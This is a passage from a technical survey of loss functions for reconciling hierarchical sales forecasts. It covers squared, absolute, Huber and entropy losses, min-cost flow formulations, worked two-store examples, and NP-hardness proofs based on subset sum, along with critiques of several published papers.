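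With many overlapping categories, writing out all such inequalities is impractical because the standard elimination method can take doubly exponential time. *ProCAST* (Xue, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids elimination by keeping the hidden parts as variables. It chooses $x \ge 0$ to make $Sx$ as close as possible to the forecast totals, which is again non-negative least squares. In the terms used here, the parts are series with a lower bound of zero and no weight in the loss. The resulting totals are unique even when many sets of parts produce them.

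Xue and colleagues showed how restrictive the hidden bounds are by drawing 500,000 random points for the category structure of a real data set. Only 931 were possible. This exaggerates the difficulty, because forecasts are not random points. They also tested 22 forecasting models on a British online retailer's sales, with more than 2,000 products in 14 overlapping categories. Every model produced some impossible forecasts. The root mean square error was typically just under 2,000 units, and moving the impossible forecasts to the closest possible ones changed it by at most 1 unit for 21 of the models. The other, a simple linear model, improved from 2,411 to 2,330.

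The paper's main reported gain on these data, about 5%, comes from a different step that learns a correction matrix from the previous 72 days. That step can also remove systematic errors in the base forecasts, so we can infer little from the gain about the value of the bounds themselves.

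## How the choice of loss changes the answer

The forecast that minimises the adjustment loss can be very different from the one that minimises forecast error or the cost of a stock decision. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which two stores have uncertain demand, with means of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 20 and 10, and management has fixed the total at 85. An unsold unit costs 1 at either store, while a missing unit costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second. Minimising the squared changes to the two means gives (32.5, 52.5) with equal weights and (28, 57) with inverse variances as weights. The allocation with the lowest expected cost is (51.1, 33.9). Using the two reconciled forecasts as stock levels would raise the expected cost by 35% and 58%, respectively.

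*Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) proposes reconciling car sales forecasts by minimising the weighted absolute changes to the base forecasts. It describes this as empirical risk minimisation, but that term normally means minimising the average error on past outcomes, which the paper's objective does not measure.

### Which errors suit which loss

We can choose an adjustment loss by considering what kind of errors the base forecasts make. Suppose the outcome is a coherent vector $y$, and each base forecast differs from the corresponding entry of $y$ by an independent random error. Maximum likelihood then picks the coherent vector that makes the base forecasts most probable.

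If the errors are independent and Gaussian with variances $\sigma_i^2$, their joint density is proportional to $\exp\bigl(-\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2\bigr)$. Maximising this density is equivalent to minimising squared loss with weights $1/\sigma_i^2$. With correlated Gaussian errors, the same argument gives MinT. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto note that the reconciled errors are then Gaussian too.

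The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with a density proportional to $\exp(-|e|/b)$. Maximum likelihood then minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{|\tilde y_i - \hat y_i|}{b_i},$$

which is absolute loss with weights $1/b_i$. An error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million under the Gaussian distribution and 1 in 1,200 under the Laplace. So with Laplace errors it is much more plausible that one forecast is far off and the others are fine.

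A Laplace error with standard deviation $\sigma$ has scale $b = \sigma/\sqrt2$, so the weights in the absolute loss are proportional to $1/\sigma$, rather than $1/\sigma^2$ as in the squared loss. With the earlier error variances of 50 for the total, 100 for store A and 50 for store B, squared loss moved store A by half the gap and gave $(105, 60, 45)$. Store A has the smallest weight, so absolute loss moves it by the whole gap and gives $(100, 50, 50)$.

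### Absolute loss as a linear programme

Splitting each change into an upward and a downward part made absolute loss linear earlier. An equivalent form gives each series one extra variable $s_i$, which must be at least as large as the change in either direction:

$$\min_{\tilde y,\,s}\ \sum_i w_i s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i \ge \tilde y_i - \hat y_i,\quad s_i \ge \hat y_i - \tilde y_i,\quad C\tilde y = 0,\quad \ell \le \tilde y \le u.$$

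Since $s_i$ has a positive coefficient in the objective, it equals $|\tilde y_i - \hat y_i|$ at the minimum. Sharma and colleagues use this form.

They also write that the absolute differences map directly to edge costs in a minimum-cost flow. That skips a step, because an ordinary arc has one cost per unit, whereas absolute loss falls until the flow reaches the base forecast and rises after that. The remedy is to split each arc into two parallel arcs. The first has a capacity equal to the base forecast and a cost of −1 per unit, and the second carries any further flow at a cost of +1. (With weights, the costs are $-w_i$ and $+w_i$.)

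| Arc | Capacity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Total, up to the forecast | 100 | −1 |
| Total, beyond it | ∞ | +1 |
| Store A, up to the forecast | 70 | −1 |
| Store A, beyond it | ∞ | +1 |
| Store B, up to the forecast | 50 | −1 |
| Store B, beyond it | ∞ | +1 |

The arc with the lower cost always fills first, so a flow of $x$ on the two arcs of a series has a total cost of $|x - \hat y_i| - \hat y_i$. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect which flow is optimal.

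In the example, each of the first 100 units enters through the total's lower-cost arc and leaves through a store's lower-cost arc, at a combined cost of −2. The next 20 units must enter through the total's higher-cost arc but can still leave through the stores' lower-cost arcs, so their combined cost is 0. Any further unit would have a cost of +2. The minimum cost is therefore −200, and adding back the constant, $100 + 70 + 50 = 220$, gives a total change of 20.

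Bounds change the arc capacities. If store A can sell at most 60 units, it keeps only its first arc, with a capacity of 60. The total change is still 20, since store A's forecast can fall by 10 and the other two can absorb the rest. The limit therefore has a shadow price of zero, compared with 5 under squared loss. Once the limit is below 50, each further unit cut from it adds 2 to the loss.

If the reconciled forecasts must be whole numbers but the base forecasts are not, a third arc is enough. Suppose store A's forecast is 70.3. Selling 70 units misses it by 0.3 and selling 71 misses it by 0.7, so the 71st unit increases the error by 0.4. The first arc therefore carries up to 70 units at a cost of −1 each, the second carries one unit at +0.4, and the third carries any further units at +1 each. All capacities are whole numbers, so a whole-number optimum exists. *Automobile demand forecasting*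 instead uses mixed-integer programming, which also handles hierarchies that are not networks but is much harder to solve in general.

### Ties and corner solutions

The two-store example has a whole triangle of optimal forecasts. Any way of sharing the 20 units works, as long as the total only rises and the stores only fall. The corners of the triangle put the whole change on one series:

$$(120, 70, 50), \qquad (100, 50, 50), \qquad (100, 70, 30).$$

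The first is the bottom-up forecast. Top-down with forecast shares, $(100, 58.3, 41.7)$, lies on the edge between the other two.

With equal weights, the answer therefore depends on the solver. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at one of these three corners. An interior-point method approaches the middle of the optimal set and gives about $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$, the least squares answer, unless it finishes by moving to a corner.

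Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, use a third kind of algorithm, which solves a weighted least squares problem repeatedly. For absolute loss, the weight of each series in the next round is one over the size of its current change, so the next round penalises changes to a series less if it has already moved a long way. They suggest starting from a forecast of zero for every series. In the two-store example, the first changes are 100, 70 and 50, and the first round divides the 20 units in those proportions, giving $(109.09, 63.64, 45.45)$. The second round returns the same numbers, so the algorithm stops. If it starts at $(120, 70, 50)$, it stays there. The starting point therefore affects which of the tied forecasts the algorithm returns. Wang, Wang and colleagues write that any coherent starting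 point will do because the loss is convex, but convexity guarantees only that the loss is minimal.

A forecaster can break the tie by minimising absolute loss first and then choosing the optimal forecast with the smallest squared changes, which here is $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$. A likelihood argument leads to the same forecast. With Laplace errors of equal scale, every point of the triangle is equally likely, and averaging all coherent vectors in proportion to their likelihood gives changes of equal size by symmetry.

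Unequal weights also break the tie, but a small change in them can change the answer sharply. If the other stores have weight 1, store B takes all 20 units when its weight is 0.99 and none when it is 1.01. Under squared loss, the same change would barely affect the answer.

In larger hierarchies, minimising weighted absolute loss can give the same forecasts as the bottom-up method. This happens if the weight of every bottom-level series is greater than the combined weights of all the aggregates that contain it. Moving a bottom-level series one unit away from its base forecast then adds its own weight to the loss and reduces the loss on those aggregates by at most their combined weights. Any departure from the bottom-up forecast therefore increases the total loss, whatever the base forecasts are.

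Some of the simulations by Wang, Wang and colleagues are apparently of this kind. They have nine bottom-level series in three groups and a total. Structural scaling weights the absolute loss for each series by one over the square root of the number of bottom-level series it sums. If each group has three members, the group and the total together weigh $1/\sqrt3 + 1/\sqrt9 = 0.91$, less than the bottom-level weight of 1. In the simulation with mixed normal errors, absolute loss with these weights reduced the root mean square error over twelve periods by 0.794%, and bottom-up reduced it by 0.793%. The tiny difference is consistent with their use of a smooth approximation to absolute loss.

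Statistical offices face a similar choice when they alter published tables to protect confidential figures and need the altered tables to add up. According to Castro (2011), they mostly used absolute distance because it gives simpler optimisation problems, although Euclidean distance reduces the largest deviations. *Perspective Reformulations of the CTA Problem with L2 Distances* (2014) confirms that Euclidean distance produces more useful tables, at the price of harder problems. (The difficulty there comes from yes-or-no decisions about the direction in which to move each confidential figure, which ordinary reconciliation doesn't have.)

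### A total entered as 1,000

People often recommend absolute loss because it resists outliers. Suppose someone types 1,000 instead of 100 for head office's forecast, so the base forecast is $(1000, 70, 50)$ and the gap is 880. Squared loss with equal weights gives $(706.67, 363.33, 343.33)$, which is useless for all three series.

Absolute loss can give $(120, 70, 50)$, which corrects the mistake, but $(1000, 950, 50)$ and every weighted average of the two have the same total change of 880. With a single constraint and equal weights, the problem contains no information about which side of the equation is wrong.

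A second breakdown of the same total changes this. Suppose the company also forecasts 80 units of tea and 45 of coffee, which sum to 125. If the reconciled total is $T$, the smallest possible sum of absolute changes is

$$|T - 1000| + |T - 120| + |T - 125|.$$

The median of the three competing totals minimises this sum, so $T = 125$. The mistyped forecast moves by 875, and the two store forecasts move by a combined 5. Typing 10,000 would give the same answer, and the correct entry of 100 would give 120. Squared loss gives a total of 561.25 with the mistake and 111.25 without it.

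The protection depends on how much the extra constraints determine. If someone mistypes store A's forecast as 700, the competing totals are 100, 750 and 125, and the median is again 125. The stores' forecasts must therefore fall by 625 in total, but the reduction could come from either store. Ruling out negative sales narrows the possibilities, because store B's forecast can then fall by at most 50 units. Forecasts for tea and coffee within each store would narrow them further.

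Franca Lila (2023), in *Essays on Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting*, also treats some base forecasts as outliers in a regression, and applies robust estimators to Brazilian unemployment and electricity data. For unemployment, the thesis's English abstract reports consistent gains over state-of-the-art methods, while the Portuguese one describes performance equivalent to theirs. (The robust method of Aikawa and colleagues, by contrast, keeps a squared loss.)

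### Huber loss

Huber loss is squared for small changes and linear for large ones. For a change $d$ and a threshold $\delta$, it is

$$\rho(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 d^2 & \text{if } |d| \le \delta,\\ \delta|d| - \tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 10, Huber loss gives the least squares answer in the original two-store example, because each series moves by only 6.67. With a threshold of 5, all the changes lie on the linear part of the loss and ties reappear. Any split of the 20 units that gives each series at least 5 is then optimal. So Huber loss doesn't guarantee a unique answer, although its ties are usually smaller than those of absolute loss. In the tea and coffee example with a total of 1,000, a threshold of 10 gives a unique reconciled total of 132.5.

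A common default for the Huber threshold is 1.345 standard deviations of the error, which retains 95% of the efficiency of least squares when errors are normal. Wang, Wang and colleagues use this default with the standard deviation of the base forecast errors. But the loss applies to adjustments, which are typically smaller than errors. If the two-store forecasts have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, each adjustment is a third of the discrepancy and has a standard deviation of $0.58\sigma$. The adjustments then stay within the threshold about 98% of the time, so Huber loss nearly always gives the least squares answer. This probably explains why Huber loss and equally weighted squared loss have identical one-step results in most of their simulations.

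One of those simulations is a harder test because three of the nine bottom-level series have Cauchy errors, whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. The other six have normal errors. The table shows the change in root mean square error for the six normal series over twelve periods, relative to the base forecasts.

| Loss | Equal weights | Weights from estimated variances |
|---|---|---|
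| Squared | +19.0% | −1.1% |
| Huber | +12.3% | −1.1% |
| Absolute | −1.2% | −0.7% |

With equal weights, squared loss spreads the errors of very inaccurate forecasts to series whose forecasts were accurate, and absolute loss prevents this. But squared loss protects the accurate forecasts about as well if the weights come from estimated error variances, because a series with very large past errors then gets almost no weight. The case for absolute loss is strongest when a bad forecast couldn't have been predicted from past errors, as with a typing mistake.

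When all the errors were normally distributed, the robust method, absolute loss with equal weights, was almost as accurate as MinT with shrinkage. For ten bottom-level series, it reduced the error across the hierarchy by 2.5% over twelve periods, compared with 2.6% for MinT and 1.3% for squared loss with equal weights.

Absolute loss performed poorly with a full covariance matrix. In the simulation with mixed normal errors, using the sample covariance raised the error across the hierarchy by 71%, while squared loss with the same matrix reduced it by 0.7%. With absolute loss, the method multiplies the changes to the forecasts by a square root of the inverse covariance matrix, which mixes the series, and then takes absolute values of the results. The loss is then no longer a sum of one term per series, and the answer depends on which square root the software uses, whereas any root gives the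 same answer under squared loss.

### The largest change, and powers in between

Another option is to make the largest change as small as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde y,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad -t \le \tilde y_i - \hat y_i \le t \ \text{ for every } i, \quad C\tilde y = 0.$$

This is also a linear programme, and it is the maximum likelihood choice if the errors are uniform between $-r$ and $r$ for some unknown $r$. For the two stores, the answer is again $(106.67, 63.33, 43.33)$. It is unique because any other way of sharing the 20 units among the three series changes at least one of them by more than 6.67.

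Larger hierarchies usually have ties, where several solutions are equally good. Suppose store B's forecast of 50 divides into 30 units sold in person and 20 delivered. Store B still has to fall by 6.67, but its two parts can share that reduction in any way, since neither needs to change by more than 6.67. The worst discrepancy sets $t$, and the other forecasts can change by any amounts that add up correctly and don't exceed $t$.

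Between absolute loss and the largest change lie the powers $\sum_i w_i|\tilde y_i - \hat y_i|^p$ with $p > 1$. These are strictly convex, so the answer is always unique, as Sharma and colleagues prove. (Powers below 1 are not convex and raise different problems.) With one constraint, the size of each change is proportional to $w_i^{-1/(p-1)}$. With equal weights, every $p$ above 1 therefore gives the same answer in the two-store example. The power matters when the weights differ. If the total has four times the weight of each store, the results are:

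| Power | Total | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100.61 | 60.30 | 40.30 |
| 2 | 102.22 | 61.11 | 41.11 |
| 4 | 104.79 | 62.40 | 42.40 |

A power near 1 exaggerates the differences in weight, while a large power almost ignores them.

### When raising and cutting cost different amounts

An asymmetric loss charges different prices for raising and cutting a forecast. The linear version is

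$$\sum_i \bigl[\,w_i^+ \max(\tilde y_i - \hat y_i,\,0) + w_i^- \max(\hat y_i - \tilde y_i,\,0)\,\bigr].$$

An asymmetric absolute loss fits the same network, with a slope of $-w_i^-$ up to the base forecast and $+w_i^+$ beyond it. Suppose the loss is 3 per unit for cutting any forecast and 1 per unit for raising it. Raising the total from 100 to 120 then gives a loss of 20, while cutting the stores by 20 gives a loss of 60, so the unique answer is $(120, 70, 50)$. If the stores' forecasts summed to 80, they would rise to 100, and every way of sharing the increase between them would give the same loss. With these weights, the reconciled total is always the higher of the two competing totals. Squaring the changes while keeping the 3-to-1 ratio gives a unique compromise, $(112, 66, 46)$.

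Wang, Wang and colleagues list the asymmetric quantile loss among those their method covers. However, their objective as printed applies the loss to the absolute value of each change. An absolute value is never negative, so the asymmetry disappears and the quantile loss reduces to absolute loss.

Sharma and colleagues propose asymmetric losses as future work because last-minute purchases are expensive when a forecast is too low. That expense depends on the outcome, so it is a reason to choose a different order quantity, but not necessarily a different adjustment loss. In Hu and Kang's example, if the first store's demand becomes less variable and the second's more variable, with the means still at 40 and 60, the best allocation changes from (51.1, 33.9) to (45.9, 39.1). No adjustment loss with fixed weights can produce both allocations from the same two means. Also, if the base forecasts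 are already high quantiles to guard against shortages, an asymmetric adjustment adds a second safety margin.

### Relative entropy

Relative entropy suits positive quantities and changes them by multiplication:

$$L(\tilde y,\hat y) = \sum_i \Bigl[\tilde y_i \log\frac{\tilde y_i}{\hat y_i} - \tilde y_i + \hat y_i\Bigr].$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\tilde y_i = \hat y_i \exp\bigl(-(C'\lambda)_i\bigr)$. For the two stores, this multiplies the total by some factor $r$ and divides both stores by it. The result adds up if $100r = 120/r$, so $r = \sqrt{1.2}$ and

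$$\tilde y = (109.54,\ 63.90,\ 45.64).$$

The reconciled total is the geometric mean of 100 and 120. The loss is strictly convex, so this answer is unique.

The weights $1/\hat y_i$ in the non-negativity theorem of Wang and colleagues come from the same loss. Its second derivative at the base forecast is $1/\hat y_i$, so squared loss with those weights is its quadratic approximation. Using the approximation changes the reconciled value from the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, 109.09. Swapping $\tilde y$ and $\hat y$ in the original loss gives the arithmetic mean, 110, and is the maximum likelihood choice if each base forecast is a Poisson count whose mean is the true value.

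Because an exponential is always positive, relative entropy keeps positive forecasts positive in any hierarchy that has a positive coherent forecast. In the earlier three-level example, with a total of 1, children of 10 and 1, and grandchildren of 5 each, the weights $1/\hat y_i$ gave a reconciled forecast of −0.43 for the smaller child. With relative entropy, that forecast is 0.21 and the total is 4.78. However, a forecast of zero stays at zero whatever the other forecasts are, and the loss is undefined for a negative base forecast.

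If the total is fixed, minimising relative entropy divides it among the stores in proportion to their forecasts, which is top-down forecasting with forecast shares. Iterative proportional fitting extends this to a table with fixed row and column totals, and finds the table with those totals that has the smallest relative entropy from the original. The method scales each row to its total, then each column, and repeats until the rows and columns all match their totals. Suppose store A's forecasts are 40 for tea and 30 for coffee, and store B's are 20 and 30. The fixed totals are 60 for store A, 40 for store B, 55 for tea and 45 for coffee. After one round, store A has 37.5 and 23.3, which add up to 0.8 more than its total. Further rounds converge to 37.1 and 22.9 for store A and 17.9 and 22.1 for store B.

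When the totals may also change, the same idea applies to one constraint at a time. Each step multiplies one side of a constraint and divides the other by the same factor, making both sides equal to their geometric mean. The steps cycle through the constraints until all hold.

(Relative entropy between forecasts is not the same as relative entropy between probability distributions. For the stores with means of 40 and 60 and a total of 85, the first gives (34, 51). Choosing the closest distribution whose means sum to 85 gives (28.7, 56.3), according to Hu and Kang, because it also takes into account that the first store's demand is more uncertain.)

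The losses give more clearly different answers with the mistyped total than in the original example. The table shows the reconciled total when the store forecasts are 70 and 50 and the product forecasts are 80 and 45.

| Loss, equal weights | Head office enters 100 | Head office enters 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 120.0 | 125.0 |
| Huber, threshold 10 | 112.5 | 132.5 |
| Relative entropy | 114.5 | 246.6 |
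| Power 1.5 | 114.9 | 415.0 |
| Squared | 111.3 | 561.3 |
| Largest change | 108.3 | 706.7 |

### Correct medians do not add up

Correct forecasts of medians can fail to add up, although reconciling with any of these losses assumes that a discrepancy means some forecast is wrong. Suppose sales at two stores are independent and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Each store's median is $\log 2 = 0.693$, and the two medians sum to 1.386, but the median of total sales is 1.678. A forecaster who knows the distributions exactly and reports medians will therefore report $(1.678, 0.693, 0.693)$, which is incoherent.

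Reconciliation makes these forecasts worse as medians. Squared loss with equal weights gives $(1.581, 0.790, 0.790)$, so sales fall below the forecast 55% of the time at each store and 47% of the time for the total, instead of 50%. The sum of the three expected absolute errors rises from 2.438 to 2.450. Absolute adjustment loss also has this problem. One of its optimal answers, bottom-up, keeps the stores' medians but lowers the total to 1.386, which total sales exceed 60% of the time.

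The size of the discrepancy depends on how the series move together. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two gamma-distributed series, each with a median of 1.678, so the medians sum to 3.356. The median of the total is 3.672 if the series are uncorrelated, 3.420 with a correlation of 0.78 and 3.828 with a correlation of −0.66. Hu and Kang prove that, for continuous distributions, quantiles add at every probability level only if the series always rise and fall together.

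According to the 2022 commentary, medians add if the separate distributions are symmetric. This holds for independent series but not in general. Suppose the unit sales of two stores are (40, 50), (50, 40) or (60, 60), with equal probability. Each store's distribution is symmetric around 50, but the total is 90, 90 or 120, so its median is 90, not 100.

Any error measure that the mean minimises has coherent best forecasts, because means add. The commentary's claim that squared error is the only such measure is therefore also too strong. Hu and Kang describe a family of these measures, the Bregman losses, which includes the swapped version of relative entropy with the outcome in place of the base forecast.

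The discrepancy can be very large for higher quantiles. Hu and Kang compared two ways of calculating a national 95% quantile for Australian tourism from the same forecast distribution for 76 regions, either by summing the regions' 95% quantiles or by taking the 95% quantile of the regions' sum. Over 28 quarters, the median difference was 1.6 times the width of the national 90% prediction interval. A forecaster who needs medians or other quantiles should therefore reconcile the joint distribution and then take each series' quantile, even though the published figures will not add up.

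## Losses that make the problem hard

The losses compared so far are convex, so solvers can find the best coherent forecast even in large hierarchies. Some planning problems call for a loss that isn't convex. If a manager has to approve every changed forecast, the work depends on how many forecasts change, not on how far they move. The corresponding loss is the number of nonzero entries in $\tilde y - \hat y$. Minimising it also helps find typing mistakes, because it gives the smallest set of wrong forecasts that could explain the discrepancies. This loss is usually called the zero-norm, or $\ell_0$, although it isn't a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count.

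Other costs move in steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a company that reserves trucks, with a loss for each series that depends on its change $d$:

$$f(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |d| \le \tau_1,\\ c_1 & \text{if } \tau_1 < |d| \le \tau_2,\\ c_2 & \text{if } \tau_2 < |d| \le \tau_3,\\ c_3 & \text{if } |d| > \tau_3. \end{cases}$$

The thresholds represent truck sizes, but they model truck costs only roughly, because the number of trucks depends on the forecast itself and not just on the size of the change. If a truck holds 20 units, raising a forecast from 39 to 41 adds a truck, while raising it from 41 to 59 adds none.

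Reconciliation is NP-hard when the loss counts the number of changed forecasts, as Sharma and colleagues state, but their proof has a gap. They also state that reconciliation takes polynomial time for every power loss $\sum_i|\tilde y_i-\hat y_i|^p$ with $p > 0$, which is false for $p < 1$. A small tree is enough to show both points.

### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P = NP. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many instances can still be easy.

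The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show that a known NP-hard problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. Here the known problem is subset sum, which is to decide whether some of the given positive whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ add up to exactly a target $t$.

### Subset sum on a three-level tree

Suppose a company has $k$ regions with two stores in each. The forecast for total sales is $t$, the forecast for every region is 0, and the two stores in region $i$ have forecasts $a_i$ and 0. We want to change as few forecasts as possible.

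In each region, the three forecasts $(0, a_i, 0)$ don't add up, so at least one of them must change. That makes at least $k$ changes in all. If only one of the three changes, there are three ways to do it:

- raise the region to $a_i$;
- cut the first store to 0;
- cut the second store to $-a_i$.

The region ends at $a_i$ in the first case and at 0 in the other two. A coherent forecast with exactly $k$ changes therefore has one change in each region and leaves the total at $t$. The values $a_i$ of the regions that don't end at 0 must sum to $t$, so they solve the subset sum problem.

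Conversely, if some of the numbers sum to $t$, then raising the regions with those numbers to $a_i$ and cutting the first store to 0 in every other region takes exactly $k$ changes. So $k$ changes are enough if and only if some subset sums to $t$, and an algorithm that minimises the number of changes also solves subset sum. The tree has only $3k+1$ series, so it is quick to write down. Requiring non-negative forecasts rules out the third option, but the proof still holds.

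With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the answer depends on the target. The table shows each region's two stores in brackets and the changed forecasts in bold.

| | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | $t$ | 0 (3, 0) | 0 (5, 0) | 0 (8, 0) | |
| Reconciled, $t = 11$ | 11 | **3** (3, 0) | 0 (**0**, 0) | **8** (8, 0) | 3 |
| Reconciled, $t = 10$ | **11** | **3** (3, 0) | 0 (**0**, 0) | **8** (8, 0) | 4 |

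Three changes are enough for a target of 11, since $3 + 8 = 11$. A target of 10 takes four, because no subset sums to 10. $k+1$ changes always suffice, because we can pick any set of regions and change the total to match. The hard part is deciding whether $k$ changes are enough.

(The networks of Sharma and colleagues list some series of a tree more than once, since a region is both a node and an arc. Sharing a weight of 1 among the copies of each series gives the same problem.)

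Minimising the step loss is also NP-hard, provided the costs rise from a positive $c_1$ to $c_3$. The proof multiplies $t$ and every $a_i$ by a large whole number $M$. If $M > 3\tau_3$, some forecast in each region has to move by more than $\tau_3$, so the loss is at least $kc_3$. If the loss is exactly $kc_3$, all the other changes are at most $\tau_1$. Each region then ends within $2\tau_1$ of either 0 or $Ma_i$, and the chosen $Ma_i$ sum to within $(2k+1)\tau_1$ of $Mt$. That sum and $Mt$ are both multiples of $M$, so they must be equal if $M$ is also larger than $(2k+1)\tau_1$.

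### Powers below 1

When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the function $|d|^p$ is concave on each side of zero, so one large change costs less than two smaller ones with the same sum. With $p = \tfrac12$, for example, moving one forecast by 4 costs 2, while moving two forecasts by 2 each costs 2.83. In general,

$$|u|^p + |v|^p \ \ge\ |u+v|^p,$$

with equality only if $u$ or $v$ is zero.

Now use the same tree. If region $i$ ends at $x$, its own forecast has moved by $x$, and the changes to its two stores sum to $x - a_i$. The loss in that region is therefore at least

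$$|x|^p + |a_i - x|^p \ \ge\ a_i^p,$$

and it equals $a_i^p$ only if $x$ is 0 or $a_i$. The loss for the whole tree is at least $\sum_i a_i^p$, and a coherent forecast can attain this value exactly when some subset sums to $t$. Given an optimal forecast, we only have to check whether the total is still $t$ and every region is at 0 or $a_i$. Finding an optimal forecast is therefore NP-hard.

For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 with $p = \tfrac12$, the smallest loss is $\sqrt3 + \sqrt5 + \sqrt8 \approx 6.80$ when the target is 11. When the target is 10, the smallest loss is about 7.48, which regional values of 2, 0 and 8 achieve.

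The difficulty disappears under absolute loss ($p = 1$). Each region is no longer limited to two values, because any $x$ between 0 and $a_i$ gives the same loss, $a_i$. The regions can therefore reach every total from 0 to 16 at a loss of 16.

Sharma and colleagues use a linear programme for $p = 1$ and a quadratic programme for $p = 2$ in their proof, and their theorem assigns all other powers to convex optimisation. But $|d|^p$ is convex only if $p \geq 1$. With that restriction, the theorem holds if the solution is computed to a chosen accuracy rather than exactly, since the exact answer can be irrational.

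The result for powers below 1 was already in the optimisation literature. In *A note on the complexity of Lp minimization*, Ge, Jiang and Ye (2011) prove that minimising $\sum_j |x_j|^p$ subject to $Ax = b$ is strongly NP-hard for $0 \le p < 1$, meaning that it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. Reconciliation has this form, with $x = \tilde y - \hat y$, $A = C$ and $b = -C\hat y$. Their proof puts arbitrary whole numbers into $A$, but aggregation constraints contain only 0, 1 and −1. The tree shows that the problem is hard even for an ordinary hierarchy.

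*Complexity of Unconstrained L_2-L_p Minimization* (2011) proves that the problem is still strongly NP-hard in the worst case when a penalty replaces the exact constraints, and also when the loss is smoothed.

### Why local search is not enough

Ge and colleagues describe the problem as both hard and easy. It is easy in the sense that local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, are easy to find. For powers below 1, the local minima are exactly the basic solutions, in which the columns of $C$ for the changed series are linearly independent.

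The bottom-up forecast is a local minimum for every power below 1, whatever the base forecasts are, because it changes only the aggregates, whose columns in $C = [\,I\;\;-A\,]$ form an identity matrix. In the example with a target of 11, it sets the regions to 3, 5 and 8 and the total to 16. Its loss with $p = \tfrac12$ is 9.03, compared with 6.80 for the best forecast, but a search that takes only small steps that reduce the loss will never leave it.

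### The gap in the published proof

Sharma and colleagues start from a logic puzzle called Exact-1-in-3-SAT. Each clause lists three variables, some of them possibly negated, and the task is to make exactly one entry in every clause true. They turn each clause into a linear equation with an extra variable $\sigma_j$, such as

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + \sigma_j = 1,$$

and argue that a loss of zero forces every $\sigma_j$ to be zero and so gives a solution to the puzzle.

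That doesn't follow, because nothing forces the variables to be 0 or 1. Take four variables and a clause for each of the four possible triples. The puzzle has no solution: if one variable is true, the triple without it has no true entry, and if two or more are true, some triple contains two of them. But setting every variable to ⅓ satisfies all four equations with every $\sigma_j$ at zero. (The equations for clauses with negations also have the wrong constant on the right-hand side.)

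The proof is also based on the wrong problem, which is whether the loss can be zero. When every series has a base forecast, a loss of zero means that the forecasts already add up, and one matrix multiplication is enough to check that. A hardness proof has to be based on whether some positive number of changes is enough to make the forecasts add up, as the proof with the tree is.

### Dynamic programming on a tree

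Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. If they are moderate, we can list every possible sum, and the same idea solves reconciliation on a tree.

One algorithm builds a table for each series. For each whole-number value the series could take, the table gives the lowest possible total loss for that series and everything below it. At the bottom level, this is the series' own loss. For a parent, the algorithm finds the way to split each value among the children that gives the lowest total loss, then adds the parent's own loss. At the top, it picks the value with the lowest entry and traces the chosen splits back down the hierarchy.

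In the example, the table for region 1 gives a loss of 1 for the values 0 and 3, and a loss of 2 for every other value. Combining the three regions gives a loss of 3 for totals of 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16, and a loss of 4 for all others. The last step adds 1 to every total except the target. The minimum is then 3 for a target of 11 and 4 for a target of 10. The 4 can be reached either by keeping the total at 10 or by moving it to a total whose combined regional loss is 3.

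If values run from 0 to $U$, combining two tables takes about $U^2$ steps, so the work for the whole tree grows roughly as the number of series times $U^2$. This is manageable for sales in the hundreds or thousands but impractical for thirty-digit numbers, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness result. If the base forecasts, bounds and thresholds are whole numbers, a search restricted to whole numbers still includes an optimal solution on a tree, for any of the losses in this section. The method doesn't extend directly to crossed groupings, because a series can have two parents and the tables can't be combined one branch at a time.

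*Differential Privacy of Hierarchical Census Data* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Zhu, 2020) uses such tables to make noisy census counts add up as non-negative whole numbers. It uses a squared loss, and the structure of the resulting cost functions allows a polynomial-time algorithm, which was tested on data covering more than 300 million people. A loss that counts changes needs the slower general method, because its tables jump up and down, like the one for region 1.

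### Mixed-integer solvers and absolute loss

A mixed-integer solver handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it works for crossed groupings too. To count changes, give each series a variable $z_i$ that must be 0 or 1 and solve

$$\min\ \sum_i w_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\tilde y_i - \hat y_i| \le M_i z_i, \quad C\tilde y = 0, \quad \ell \le \tilde y \le u.$$

The binary variable $z_i$ must be 1 for the forecast of series $i$ to change, and the constant $M_i$ limits the size of that change. $M_i$ must be at least as large as any change the forecast could need, and the box bounds give such a value. A step loss needs one such binary variable for each step. Solvers can take very long on hard instances, but they also report how far the loss of the best forecast found so far could be from the optimum.

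If we let $z_i$ be a fraction, its best value is $|\tilde y_i - \hat y_i|/M_i$, and the problem becomes absolute loss with weights $w_i/M_i$. Absolute loss is therefore a natural convex substitute, and its minimum is a lower bound on the weighted number of changes. When no bounds bind, a corner solution of this linear programme changes at most as many series as there are constraints. In the three-region tree, this is at most four changes, whereas the minimum is three or four.

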